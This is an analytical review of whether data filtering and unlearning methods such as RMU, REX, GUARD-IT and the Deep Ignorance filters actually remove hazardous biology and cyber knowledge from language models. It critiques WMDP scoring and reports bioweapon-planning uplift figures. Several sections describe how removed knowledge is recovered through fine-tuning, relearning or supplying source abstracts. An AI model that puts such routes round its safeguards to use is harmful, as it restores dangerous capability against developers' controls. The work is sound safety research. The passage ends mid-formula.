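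Anthropic's documents confirm that it applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, but not that it filtered CBRN material from the training data. The *System Card* (2025) says Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed those safeguards, and so applied them as a precaution. On training data it mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, which could describe a spam filter as easily as a CBRN filter. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and access controls, but not data filtering. The longer safeguards report has much the same list, although Anthropic published it with redactions. The claim that Opus 4's data was filtered for CBRN material therefore rests on one commenter's word. Even if it is true, we can learn little from it about what filtering achieves,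 because Anthropic has not described an unfiltered Opus 4 for comparison.

The system card is more useful for comparing how well models answer questions with how much they help people plan. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. Expert graders judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, beat human experts on 18 of them, while Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 each did so on 17. In a separate trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift, or the ratio of the average score with a model to the average with only the internet, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round.

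So two models with the same score on the knowledge questions differed considerably in how much they helped people, and the one that helped most had scored slightly below its predecessor. The evidence is thin, because each group had only eight to ten people, Anthropic considers the grading of the knowledge questions unreliable, and the Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model. All the participants also made critical errors, and a written plan is far from being a weapon. Nor did the study compare filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. Still, the knowledge questions alone would have given a company no reason for concern about Opus 4.

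Anthropic's description of the threat partly supports the idea that a few missing facts could stop a project. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic describes the processes involved as prone to failure and frequently having "one or more bottleneck steps". But the same experts thought that AI would contribute mainly through long, repeated assistance. Anthropic therefore expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it designs its safeguards to interrupt that kind of guidance. It acknowledges that they protect less well where a small amount of help would be enough. A filter could add most to the classifiers where a project depends on a single decisive fact, but Anthropic considers that case less likely.

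### gpt-oss

OpenAI has disclosed more about its filtering, at least for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It filtered their training data with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also roughly halved several biology-related datasets.

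They tested whether this had made a difference by comparing the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that matched it on general science and mathematics tests but whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They added that attackers might also not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss further on biology text.

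The comparison is weaker evidence against filtering than that conclusion suggests. Wallace and colleagues identify the halving of the biology data as the difference between the models, so the comparison tests that halving. The CBRN filter may have had an effect that this comparison could not reveal. The models were also not a matched pair and could have differed in many other ways, any of which might have hidden a loss.

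Halving a dataset is also a poor imitation of removing hazardous knowledge. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in only one document had a 50% chance of disappearing, while a fact that appeared in ten had about a 0.1% chance. Most of what a biology test covers probably appears in many documents, so the average score could stay the same even if the model lost a lot of rare material, though that material may not have been decisive.

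The final model retained a lot of biology knowledge. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and gave it a web browser. It answered long written questions about biological threats better than the human experts in their comparison, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. On external tests it did about as well on average as o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. These results are a useful estimate of what a well-funded attacker could get from the released weights. But the study had no unfiltered gpt-oss that had gone through the same training, so it can't show how much the filter reduced what that attacker could get.

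### What developers said in 2026

Anthropic's public descriptions of its training data have barely changed. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, Anthropic again refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods" without mentioning weapons.

*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing model weights. It also cites the experiment by Chen and colleagues as a sign that filtering can weaken a model's ability in one field and leave others largely intact. The experiment supports that for a model that scores close to chance, but it is weak grounds for releasing a strong one, particularly as Chen and colleagues left for future work the question of how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning. In its own study of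 protein models, AISI found filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI company, have researched a related method, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in July 2026 as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer. According to AE Studio (2026), the method trains a model so that chosen kinds of dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, sit in separate modules that a developer can remove before release. AE Studio reports that one model trained this way performed as well as several models trained separately from scratch. This could make O'Brien's proposal of two versions much cheaper, because a company could keep the modules for registered scientists and publish the rest. AE Studio also reports that the knowledge stayed out when simulated attackers tried to train it back in, but its announcement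 gives no scores, so readers can't tell which hazardous questions the reduced model could still answer.

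## Whether removal reaches the most hazardous questions

Testing the most dangerous knowledge separately is one way to find out whether unlearning has left it in place. Two studies have come close to doing this, both with RMU, the unlearning method published alongside WMDP. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested RMU on biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish and found that it worked about as well on those as on the public ones. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) found that after RMU, their model scored below chance on multiple-choice questions, but more than a third of its written answers to the most hazardous questions still contained practical detail.

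### How RMU works

RMU fine-tunes a model so that its activations become very large on hazardous text and stay the same on harmless text. For biology, the hazardous text came from research papers, including those used by the writers of the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, it came from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had rated as highly detailed about offensive techniques. RMU does not train on the WMDP questions themselves, because Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge by training on only a sample of it.

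The training works as follows.

1. The developer picks one layer, fairly early in the model (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B), and draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout.
2. The model reads a passage of hazardous text. For every token t, the program measures the distance between the layer's activations M(t) and a target point c · u, where the number c sets how far out the target lies. The forget loss is the average squared distance, L_forget = mean of ‖M(t) − c · u‖².
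3. The model reads a passage of harmless text. The program compares its activations with those of an untouched copy of the model, M₀, which gives the retain loss, L_retain = mean of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖².
4. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce L_forget + α · L_retain. It then repeats the process with new passages, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

A few hundred rounds of training are enough, and they change only the chosen layer and the two before it. For Zephyr-7B, α was 1,200, so training penalized a squared change in the activations on harmless text 1,200 times as heavily as an equal squared distance from the target on hazardous text.

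The first version of the method, CUT, pushed the model's activations in a direction meant to make it resemble a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the direction made no difference, and that the method worked because it made the activations very large. RMU therefore uses a random direction and performs equally well.

RMU disrupts the model's processing of anything that resembles the hazardous collection, rather than finding and deleting particular facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. They looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. Probes trained on half of the questions did only slightly better than guessing on the other half, whichever layer they used. This is some evidence that the knowledge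 had become hard to reach, but linear probes can detect only simple patterns, and fine-tuning brought the cybersecurity score back.

This mechanism suggests that RMU's effect on the most hazardous questions should depend on how closely they resemble the hazardous text, not on how much harm the answers could do. If a sensitive question uses the same vocabulary as the public ones, RMU should reduce accuracy on it by about as much. RMU might not remove a decisive fact that appears mostly in other contexts, such as general advice on laboratory work.

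### The 122 withheld questions

To keep sensitive material out of the public WMDP, Li and colleagues had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question after the first round of flagging. They tested Zephyr-7B on the 122 biology questions they kept private, before and after unlearning, and both times its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

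The check could have detected a large failure. If RMU had affected only the public questions, the model would still have scored about 64% on the private ones. If the model had kept half of the private answers it knew, it would have scored about 44%, roughly five standard errors above chance. The result therefore makes it very unlikely that unlearning left the sensitive material as a whole untouched.

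A small failure is another matter. A blind guesser would get about 30 of the 122 questions right, but with so few questions luck makes a big difference. The standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 122) ≈ 3.9 points,

so 95% of guessers would score within about eight points of 25%, or between roughly 21 and 40 correct answers. A model that knew 12 of the answers and guessed the other 110 would get 39 or 40 right on average. About half the time it would look no different from a guesser, although it knew a tenth of the most sensitive material in the set.

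A model whose private score matches its public score could still know some of the private answers. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the public biology questions after RMU. The same score on the 122 private questions would be equivalent to knowing about 10 answers and guessing the rest. Allowing for sampling error, it would also be compatible with knowing more than 20.

Whether 10 or 20 remaining answers matter depends on how many of them are decisive, but the experts flagged questions for being sensitive, not for being decisive. An average over the private set has the same weakness as an average over the public set, although each lost or surviving answer is more likely to matter in the private set because its questions were chosen for their hazard.

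The test may also have been fairly easy for RMU. The hazardous text used in RMU's training included the papers behind the WMDP biology questions. If the private questions came from the same papers, the model had in effect been trained to fail on very similar material. An attacker's questions, however, could come from anywhere in the field.

### Written answers after unlearning

Lee and colleagues at NAVER's research laboratory applied RMU to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model about twice the size of Zephyr-7B. They tested it on the WMDP biology questions in two formats.

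In the multiple-choice format, its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 22.9%, averaged over three training runs. The scoring method is a simpler explanation for a score below 25% than the model recognising the right answers and avoiding them. Li and colleagues had taken the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. Lee and colleagues let the model write, searched the start of its reply for a letter, and counted the reply as wrong if it had none. A model that guessed blindly and failed to produce a readable letter one time in ten would score 22.5%. The guess-corrected score assumes that the model always picks an option, so it does not apply here (it would come out slightly negative).

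In the other format, the researchers removed the answer options and let the model write a short response. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared each response with the reference answer and marked it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other language models also judged whether the response contained actionable detail, such as procedures, conditions or quantities that could help someone create a biological hazard. For this judgment, the three models saw the question and the response but not the reference answer. A response counted as actionable if any of the three flagged it.

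To find the questions where the right answer was itself dangerous, the researchers then showed the judges each correct option as if a model had given it. They kept the 142 questions for which at least two judges called that answer actionable.

| Written responses | Before unlearning | After RMU | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Actionable, all questions | 45.0% | 13.8% | 69% |
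| Correct, the 142 questions | 25.4% | 9.9% | 61% |
| Actionable, the 142 questions | 88.7% | 38.7% | 56% |

On every measure, the relative fall is smaller for the 142 questions. The share of responses that were actionable fell by about 56% on these questions and by about 73% on the other 1,131. That gap is around three standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it, though another training run might give a different gap. The 142 questions make up 11% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, but they accounted for about 22% of the actionable responses before unlearning and about 31% after.

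The RMU model wrote correct answers to 8.4% of the questions, or about 107, although its multiple-choice score suggested that it knew nothing. Guessing is much less likely to succeed when there are no options to choose from. A model trained with NPO, another unlearning method, which makes the hazardous text less probable, answered only 2.5% correctly. If we take that as a rough measure of lucky guesses and lenient marking, about 75 of the RMU model's correct answers need another explanation, most likely that it still knew them.

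### What counts as actionable

The 38.7% is the most worrying figure. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a response can be actionable by this definition even if it is false. After RMU, the judges flagged 55 of the 142 responses as actionable, but the model answered only 14 questions correctly. So at least 41 of the flagged responses, about three-quarters, did not answer the question correctly.

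A response that misses the point of the question could still be harmful if it includes accurate information about materials or conditions. Alternatively, it could be made up but stated confidently, which would waste an attacker's time and supplies. That might do more to stop a project than a refusal, because an attacker who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere. The judges' labels do not distinguish between these cases.

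The results for NPO suggest that invented details are common. The NPO model answered one of the 142 questions correctly, yet the judges flagged 39.4% of its responses, slightly more than the 38.7% for the RMU model. It had also lost most of its ordinary virology, with correct written answers falling from 34.3% to 5.4%, so it probably retained little expertise. A large part of the RMU model's flagged responses may therefore also be text that only sounds specific. If so, the relative fall of 56% could understate how much useful knowledge RMU removed.

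Counting a response as flagged when only one judge flags it also raises the numbers. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently of the others. Together, the three would flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of harmless responses, which is about the share they flagged after RMU. This is only an illustration, because real judges probably make many of the same mistakes. But these three often disagreed when they graded the correct options. At least one judge considered the answer actionable for 297 questions, at least two for 142, and all three for only 77.

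Lee and colleagues found that their conclusion did not depend on where they set that cutoff. On both the 297-question and 77-question sets, the judges flagged at least 33.7% of the RMU model's responses. The result is therefore not peculiar to the 142 questions, but the check does not show whether biosecurity experts would agree with the labels.

There is some reason to think that they would not. All 142 questions come from the public version of WMDP, so human experts had already reviewed them and judged them safe to publish. Either the experts let through some dangerous answers or the language models label answers dangerous more readily. It may be both, since the experts were judging whether publishing a question would add to the risk, and many actionable facts are already in textbooks. In any case, the 142 are the most hazardous of the questions that the experts had cleared, whereas the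 earlier study used 122 that they had not cleared.

The researchers chose the 142 questions for hazard, not difficulty, but the questions seem to be harder than average. Before unlearning, the model wrote correct answers to 25.4% of them and about 45% of the rest, which makes the relative falls hard to compare. After unlearning, it was right on 9.9% of the 142 and about 8.2% of the others, nearly the same rate. The smaller relative fall on the hazardous questions comes almost entirely from the lower starting point, so it is not a sign that RMU spared them.

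### A rival method and a single run

Lee and colleagues wrote their paper to promote an alternative to unlearning called Token Inoculation. The method trains a model further on hazardous text in which a special token marks the dangerous sentences. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company running the model withholds the token from ordinary users, but the knowledge remains in the model. With the token, Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.4% on the biology questions, about the same as the original model. The researchers acknowledge that the method is therefore of no use on its own for open-weight models.

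Counting actionable responses favours methods that make a model refuse, because a refusal contains no detail. With Token Inoculation, the researchers' own method, the model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions in the written format, and the judges flagged 6.9% of its responses. An unlearned model that tries to answer and gets it wrong has many more chances to be flagged. Ordinary refusal training did better than Token Inoculation on this measure, with 3.5% of responses flagged, but it also made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless virology questions.

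Lee and colleagues may also have used a weaker version of RMU than its inventors would have. They tried six strengths at a fixed depth in the model and kept the one with the best balance between a low WMDP score and a high virology score, both multiple-choice. A developer who cared more about safety than about virology could have chosen a stronger setting. The version Lee and colleagues kept still wrote 72% as many correct virology answers as the original model, whereas RMU had reduced Zephyr-7B's multiple-choice virology score to the level of guessing.

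The written results come from one training run for each method. In the multiple-choice comparison, the three RMU runs had a standard deviation of only 0.005 on the researchers' combined measure of safety and usefulness, which is scored from 0 to 1. That is mildly reassuring, but runs with similar multiple-choice scores could still produce different written answers.

### Why the two results can both be right

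Li and colleagues asked whether unlearning worked as well on sensitive questions as on ordinary ones. The newer results are consistent with theirs on that narrow point. After RMU, Qwen2.5-14B gave correct written answers at about the same low rate whether or not the question was among the 142. Neither study gives much reason to think RMU selectively preserves dangerous facts, and this fits a method that responds to a text's subject rather than to how dangerous the text is.

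The two studies differ more over how much knowledge remains, but the earlier test was so small that it could have missed a leak as large as the one the newer study found. If Zephyr-7B had known 9.9% of the private answers, the share that Qwen2.5-14B got right on the 142 questions, it would have known 12 of the 122. A multiple-choice test of that length would fail to detect that much knowledge about half the time.

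The formats may also explain some of the difference. A multiple-choice question includes four technical options, which give the model more text resembling the hazardous collection and so may disturb its activations more than the question alone would. The damage might also affect the model's ability to match an answer to a letter more than its memory of the answer. Neither study tested these explanations. Lee and colleagues also used plain-text prompts for multiple choice and a chat format for written answers, so the options were not the only difference between the two formats.

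Very different failures can get the same multiple-choice score. The gibberish that Li and colleagues got from the unlearned Yi-34B would be useless to anyone, but a model that wrote a plausible but mistaken protocol could also score about 25%. An attacker who can check the protocol against other sources might still find it a useful start, while one who can't might be worse off than with the gibberish.

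The best-supported conclusion for developers is that a multiple-choice score at or below chance does not show that a model can no longer provide information about the hazardous subject. The evidence that the most dangerous knowledge survives better than the rest is much weaker. It depends mainly on the 56% and 69% figures, which count false details as well as true ones. Human experts could resolve much of this question by reading the 55 flagged responses and judging which are accurate and would help someone who had only a search engine.

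### The yardstick in 2026

Researchers who introduce new methods still rely mainly on the average score. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge into parts of a model that a developer can delete. REX has the same aim as the removable modules that Anthropic and AE Studio have researched, but works on a model that has already learned the material.

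REX applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The method adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text uses most heavily relative to ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts and ordinary text can change only the old ones, while the router learns to send hazardous tokens to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining hazardous knowledge.

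With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much stronger model than Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects. RMU accounted for a large part of the drop in the WMDP biology score, which was 62.9% after deleting the experts without the RMU step and 41.6% after RMU without the deletion.

The more impressive result came when Jin and colleagues gave the models ordinary fine-tuning on instructions that excluded the life sciences. A model unlearned with RMU alone recovered from 44.1% to 78.3%, almost its original level, while the REX model rose only to 42.8%. To get the REX figure, however, the developer has to put the deleted experts back before fine-tuning and remove them again afterwards, which someone who downloads the public model cannot do because they don't have those experts. When the researchers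 fine-tuned the reduced model directly, its score rose to 63.0%. This figure is more relevant for a model that strangers can retrain, and it is still clearly below RMU's 78.3%.

Jin and colleagues measure removal by average accuracy on WMDP. After correcting for guessing, a score of 32.4% is equivalent to knowing about 126 of the 1,273 biology answers, and 42.8% to knowing about 302. Neither average shows whether the known answers are textbook virology or the ones an attacker would most want. Because REX finishes with RMU, its public model might also write wrong answers full of practical detail, which a multiple-choice test would not reveal.

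The same measure can make small differences between methods look like progress. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, which compares each incoming question with a stored summary of the forbidden material. When the two are similar enough, it rotates the model's activations away from that material. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 43.1% to 26.5%, which the researchers report as an improvement on RMU's 28.2%. But with 1,987 questions, each of those scores has a standard error of about one point, so the 1.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

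Turani and colleagues used a more demanding standard in their main experiments, which made models forget invented biographies of fictional authors. They compared the probabilities that the altered model gave to different answers with those of a model that had never seen the biographies. This can detect traces of knowledge that a count of right answers would miss. But it requires something like a matched pair of models, which takes little work to make for a few fictional authors and far more for the whole of offensive cybersecurity.

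GUARD-IT also shows that a low average score doesn't mean the knowledge has been removed from the model's weights. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not unlearning by the definition used here, and anyone with a copy of them could run the original model without GUARD-IT. Yet its WMDP score is slightly lower than that of RMU, which does alter the weights.

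## Deep Ignorance: what a near-chance score does and does not show

Unlearning can leave knowledge hidden in a model's weights, which data filtering should avoid. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering works in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, published in August 2025 and revised in February 2026. Their filtered models scored within two points of chance on one version of WMDP's biology questions, but about 40% on the original version. What the experiments show about filtering depends largely on which score better measures the models' knowledge.

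### The models and the filter

The researchers came from the non-profit group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a richer mixture with many scientific papers. The models differed only in their training data.

The filter had two stages. A blocklist of about 6,200 technical terms, which another language model had drawn from WMDP's collection of hazardous papers, flagged any document containing at least two of them. A small classifier then decided whether to keep each flagged document. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later mixture. The "weak" filter treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the later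 mixture. It dropped 4.96% of those documents and replaced them with others that the classifier had cleared. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

In a trial on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even with the classifier, the weak filter dropped an article about oil prices during the pandemic and a Wikipedia page about a cancelled basketball tournament. General ability barely suffered. The average score on four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. However, the separate biology results exclude medical genetics and virology, the subject where RMU did obvious damage, because both overlap with WMDP. They therefore provide little evidence of how much ordinary virology the models lost.

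### Why the researchers rebuilt the test

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. To save their computing budget for the filtering experiments, they had trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50%, and it finished at 52.8%. This model was supposed to have the hazardous knowledge, yet it beat a rule that requires no biology by only seven points. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7% on biology and chemistry together, well below the rule. Correcting for guessing does not solve this, because the correction assumes that a model without knowledge scores 25%. The longest-answer rule would still score 28% after this correction, equivalent to knowing about 356 answers.

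To find the guessable questions, the researchers showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. Each model picked the right option between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, nearly a third of the test, compared with about 20 expected from blind guessing. Removing the 405 left 868 questions.

They also made a version with cloze scoring, in which the model never sees the options side by side. A program places each possible answer after the question in turn and measures how probable the model finds it:

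s(answer) = log P(answer | question) / length of answer.

The answer with the highest s counts as the model's choice. Without the division by length, short answers would have an advantage, since every extra word makes a text less probable. Cloze scoring prevents the model from using tricks that depend on comparing the options. It doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the researchers dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

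| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 | Cloze, 1,076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

### What changes without the guessable questions

Taking out the guessable questions lowers every score but does not make filtering look much more effective. The strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the full test and 47% on the 868 remaining questions, while the weak filter removed 42% and 51%. Cloze scoring makes a much bigger difference, with the strong filter removing the whole margin and the weak filter 84% of it.

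In 2025 O'Brien summarised the filtered models' results as "nearly at random chance". That is true of the cloze scores, but on the 868 questions both filtered models scored at least six standard errors above chance.

The filtered models may still have known very little, because the 868 questions also contain shortcuts. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three models that saw only the options, answered 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Without the 405, that is 291 of the remaining 868, or 34%. The filtered models did about as well after reading the questions as Llama did without them. But Llama is about ten times their size and probably better at using shortcuts, so some of their margin above chance could be real knowledge.

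The 405 guessable questions may test more knowledge than their name suggests. Removing biology papers from the training data should not stop a model from spotting the longest answer, yet the strong filter lowered the score on these questions by 24 points, compared with about nine on the rest. In one example from the paper, only one of the four options is a true statement, so anyone who knew some virology could pick it without seeing the question. Leaving out all 405 questions therefore probably understates how much knowledge filtering removed.

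Another of the team's experiments shows how a score can rise without any gain in knowledge. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to fill them with false biology, then added the rewritten papers to the training data of filtered models. They hoped this would suppress the hazardous knowledge further, but the models' test scores often went up. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the answers.

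Cloze scoring has the opposite weakness, since it can miss knowledge that a model has. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the 868 questions but only 46.3% with cloze scoring. Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by nine points on the 868 questions but only equalled it on cloze. To get a cloze question right, a model must assign a higher probability to the exact wording of the correct answer than to three fluent alternatives, which is harder than recognising the answer in a list. Chance also adds uncertainty, since the weak-filter model's 26.8% is compatible with knowing as many as 60 of the 1,076 answers.

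The filters therefore removed between half and nearly all of the measured knowledge. The cloze result is the better evidence that little remained, but even models that have the knowledge do badly on that test.

### Further training as a measure of absence

A low score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that something is stopping it from using knowledge it has. O'Brien and colleagues tried to distinguish these by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. A model's score should recover faster if its knowledge was only suppressed than if it has to learn the material from the new text.

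For comparison, Deep Ignorance also tested circuit breaking on the unfiltered model. This method is applied after training and, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. At first it did slightly better than filtering on the 868 questions, but its effect wore off after a small amount of further training. The filtered models' scores also rose with further training, but stayed clearly below the unfiltered model's.

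The researchers then repeated the exercise with Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous subjects. The models with circuit breaking still recovered, but the filtered models did not improve. Unrelated articles could hardly have taught a model the answers to WMDP, so the suppressed knowledge must still have been in the weights of the models with circuit breaking. This is the study's clearest evidence that two models with similar low scores can contain different knowledge.

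Other researchers have also found that suppression tends to wear off. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, and none could withstand a determined attempt at relearning. A newer method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) does better, at least for a while. After a little relearning, a model unlearned with NPO rose from 26% to 51%, while a version with the newer protection stayed at 26%. The protected model reached 36% with 60 relearning examples, which is very little data compared with 300 million tokens.

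Filtering is more durable, but its supporters have sometimes overstated this. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Stephen Casper, one of its leaders, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But its scores did rise with further training. O'Brien and colleagues claim more modestly that filtering resists tampering but would not withstand unlimited amounts of good data. They hope this is enough against attackers who have little data. They also note that anyone able to run a short round of further training could run a longer one at little extra cost. Collecting suitable text would be harder, and could require expert help and tens of thousands of dollars.

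How durable filtering appears also depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of up to a billion parameters on data without medical documents. These models needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 3,000 times as much text without closing the gap. The two studies differ in their models and subjects, but the difference in measure probably matters most. Glarou and Jaggi measured the average loss over all the words in a text, which a model can reduce by learning the vocabulary and style of medical writing before it learns many facts.

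Slow relearning may not show that knowledge is absent. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the gap in relearning speed could vanish or reverse without any change in the knowledge either model contained. This weakens the 300-million-token result as evidence of missing knowledge. The Wikipedia result is less affected because it depends on knowledge coming back when nothing in the new text could have supplied it.

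### When someone supplies the missing passage

The result least favourable to filtering came from an open-book test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's hazardous papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

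Circuit breaking helped because it made models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering protected against further training and against supplied abstracts when each was used alone, but no defence the researchers tried withstood both together.

How much this affects an attacker depends on where the decisive knowledge is. If it is in a paper the attacker already has, a filtered model can read the paper and use it, so filtering achieves almost nothing. If nobody has published it, the filter had nothing to remove. Filtering can make a decisive difference only when the knowledge is public but the attacker would not find it, would not see why it matters, or would have to piece it together from many sources.

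The open-book test doesn't cover those cases, because every question came with the one abstract that answered it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to a search tool that always finds the right page. A real attacker would first have to know what to search for, and a model that had learned the field might suggest that unprompted.

The test fits the researchers' original argument that a person could use the same search tool directly. If a non-expert could easily answer the questions after reading the abstracts, the model was doing nothing its user couldn't do alone. The argument is much weaker for a task that involves reading hundreds of papers and judging which to trust. O'Brien no longer accepts the argument, and now worries that the study painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He thinks filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and will work less well as models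 become more capable.

Given the open-book result, a company that keeps its weights private could offer everyone a filtered model and give only trusted scientists access to a library of the removed papers. It would not need to train a second model for the scientists.

### Small models and textbook questions

As in Anthropic's experiment, even the unfiltered model had limited hazardous knowledge. Corrected for guessing, its score on the 868 questions is equivalent to knowing the answers to about 211 of them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained on far more text, scored the equivalent of about 459. The experiment can't show whether the same filter would have kept a better-trained model from learning the additional 250 or so answers.

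The test may also have been fairly easy for the filter, as it may have been for RMU, because the filter's blocklist came from a collection that includes the papers behind WMDP's questions. The filter might work less well on dangerous knowledge that appears in other kinds of writing or is described in other terms.

A larger difficulty is that expertise involves more than giving short answers. An expert can tell which facts matter to a problem, notice when a procedure is going wrong and work out why. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so they could not have tested much of this. They acknowledge that WMDP measures factual knowledge, and that real dangerous capability may also require interpreting images and using tools.

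A recent result from a much larger model suggests that results can be very different on practical tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around three trillion parameters, while trying to preserve its general coding ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures.

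Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall of 9.5 points is almost the same as the weak filter's fall on the 868 biology questions. The biology fall was half of the margin above chance, but Kimi K3.1 Pro could still complete about nine-tenths of what the other version could, and it beat Moonshot's previous model. The two cases differ in subject, size and type of test, so comparing them can't show which difference made filtering less effective. A textbook test of the two Kimi models might have shown a much larger fall, because facts about hacking are easier to filter out than the ability to write and test code, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

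## Measuring removal by the training compute it costs

Two filtered models can both score 25% on a multiple-choice test even if one has lost far more of the subject than the other. Some researchers therefore measure removal in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They work out how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the filtered model's performance in the removed field.

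*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi of Anthropic and the independent researcher Alec Radford, reports that their best filter for removing medical knowledge set back their largest model in medicine as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

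### Filtering by token

Medical text is scattered across the web. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their training data contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore has to drop many mostly harmless pages or leave a lot of medical sentences in place. Their filter flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

Their token filter classifies each token in context, since "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security. They tried two ways of treating flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads a flagged token but isn't trained to predict it. This keeps sentences whole, though the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them. Removal replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it and has to learn from sentences with gaps.

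Token filtering still caused less collateral damage for the same effect at thresholds that dropped between 3% and 50% of all tokens. But waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective.

### From loss to compute slowdown

The calculation starts from loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. If pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t, the loss over a text of T tokens is

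L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T.

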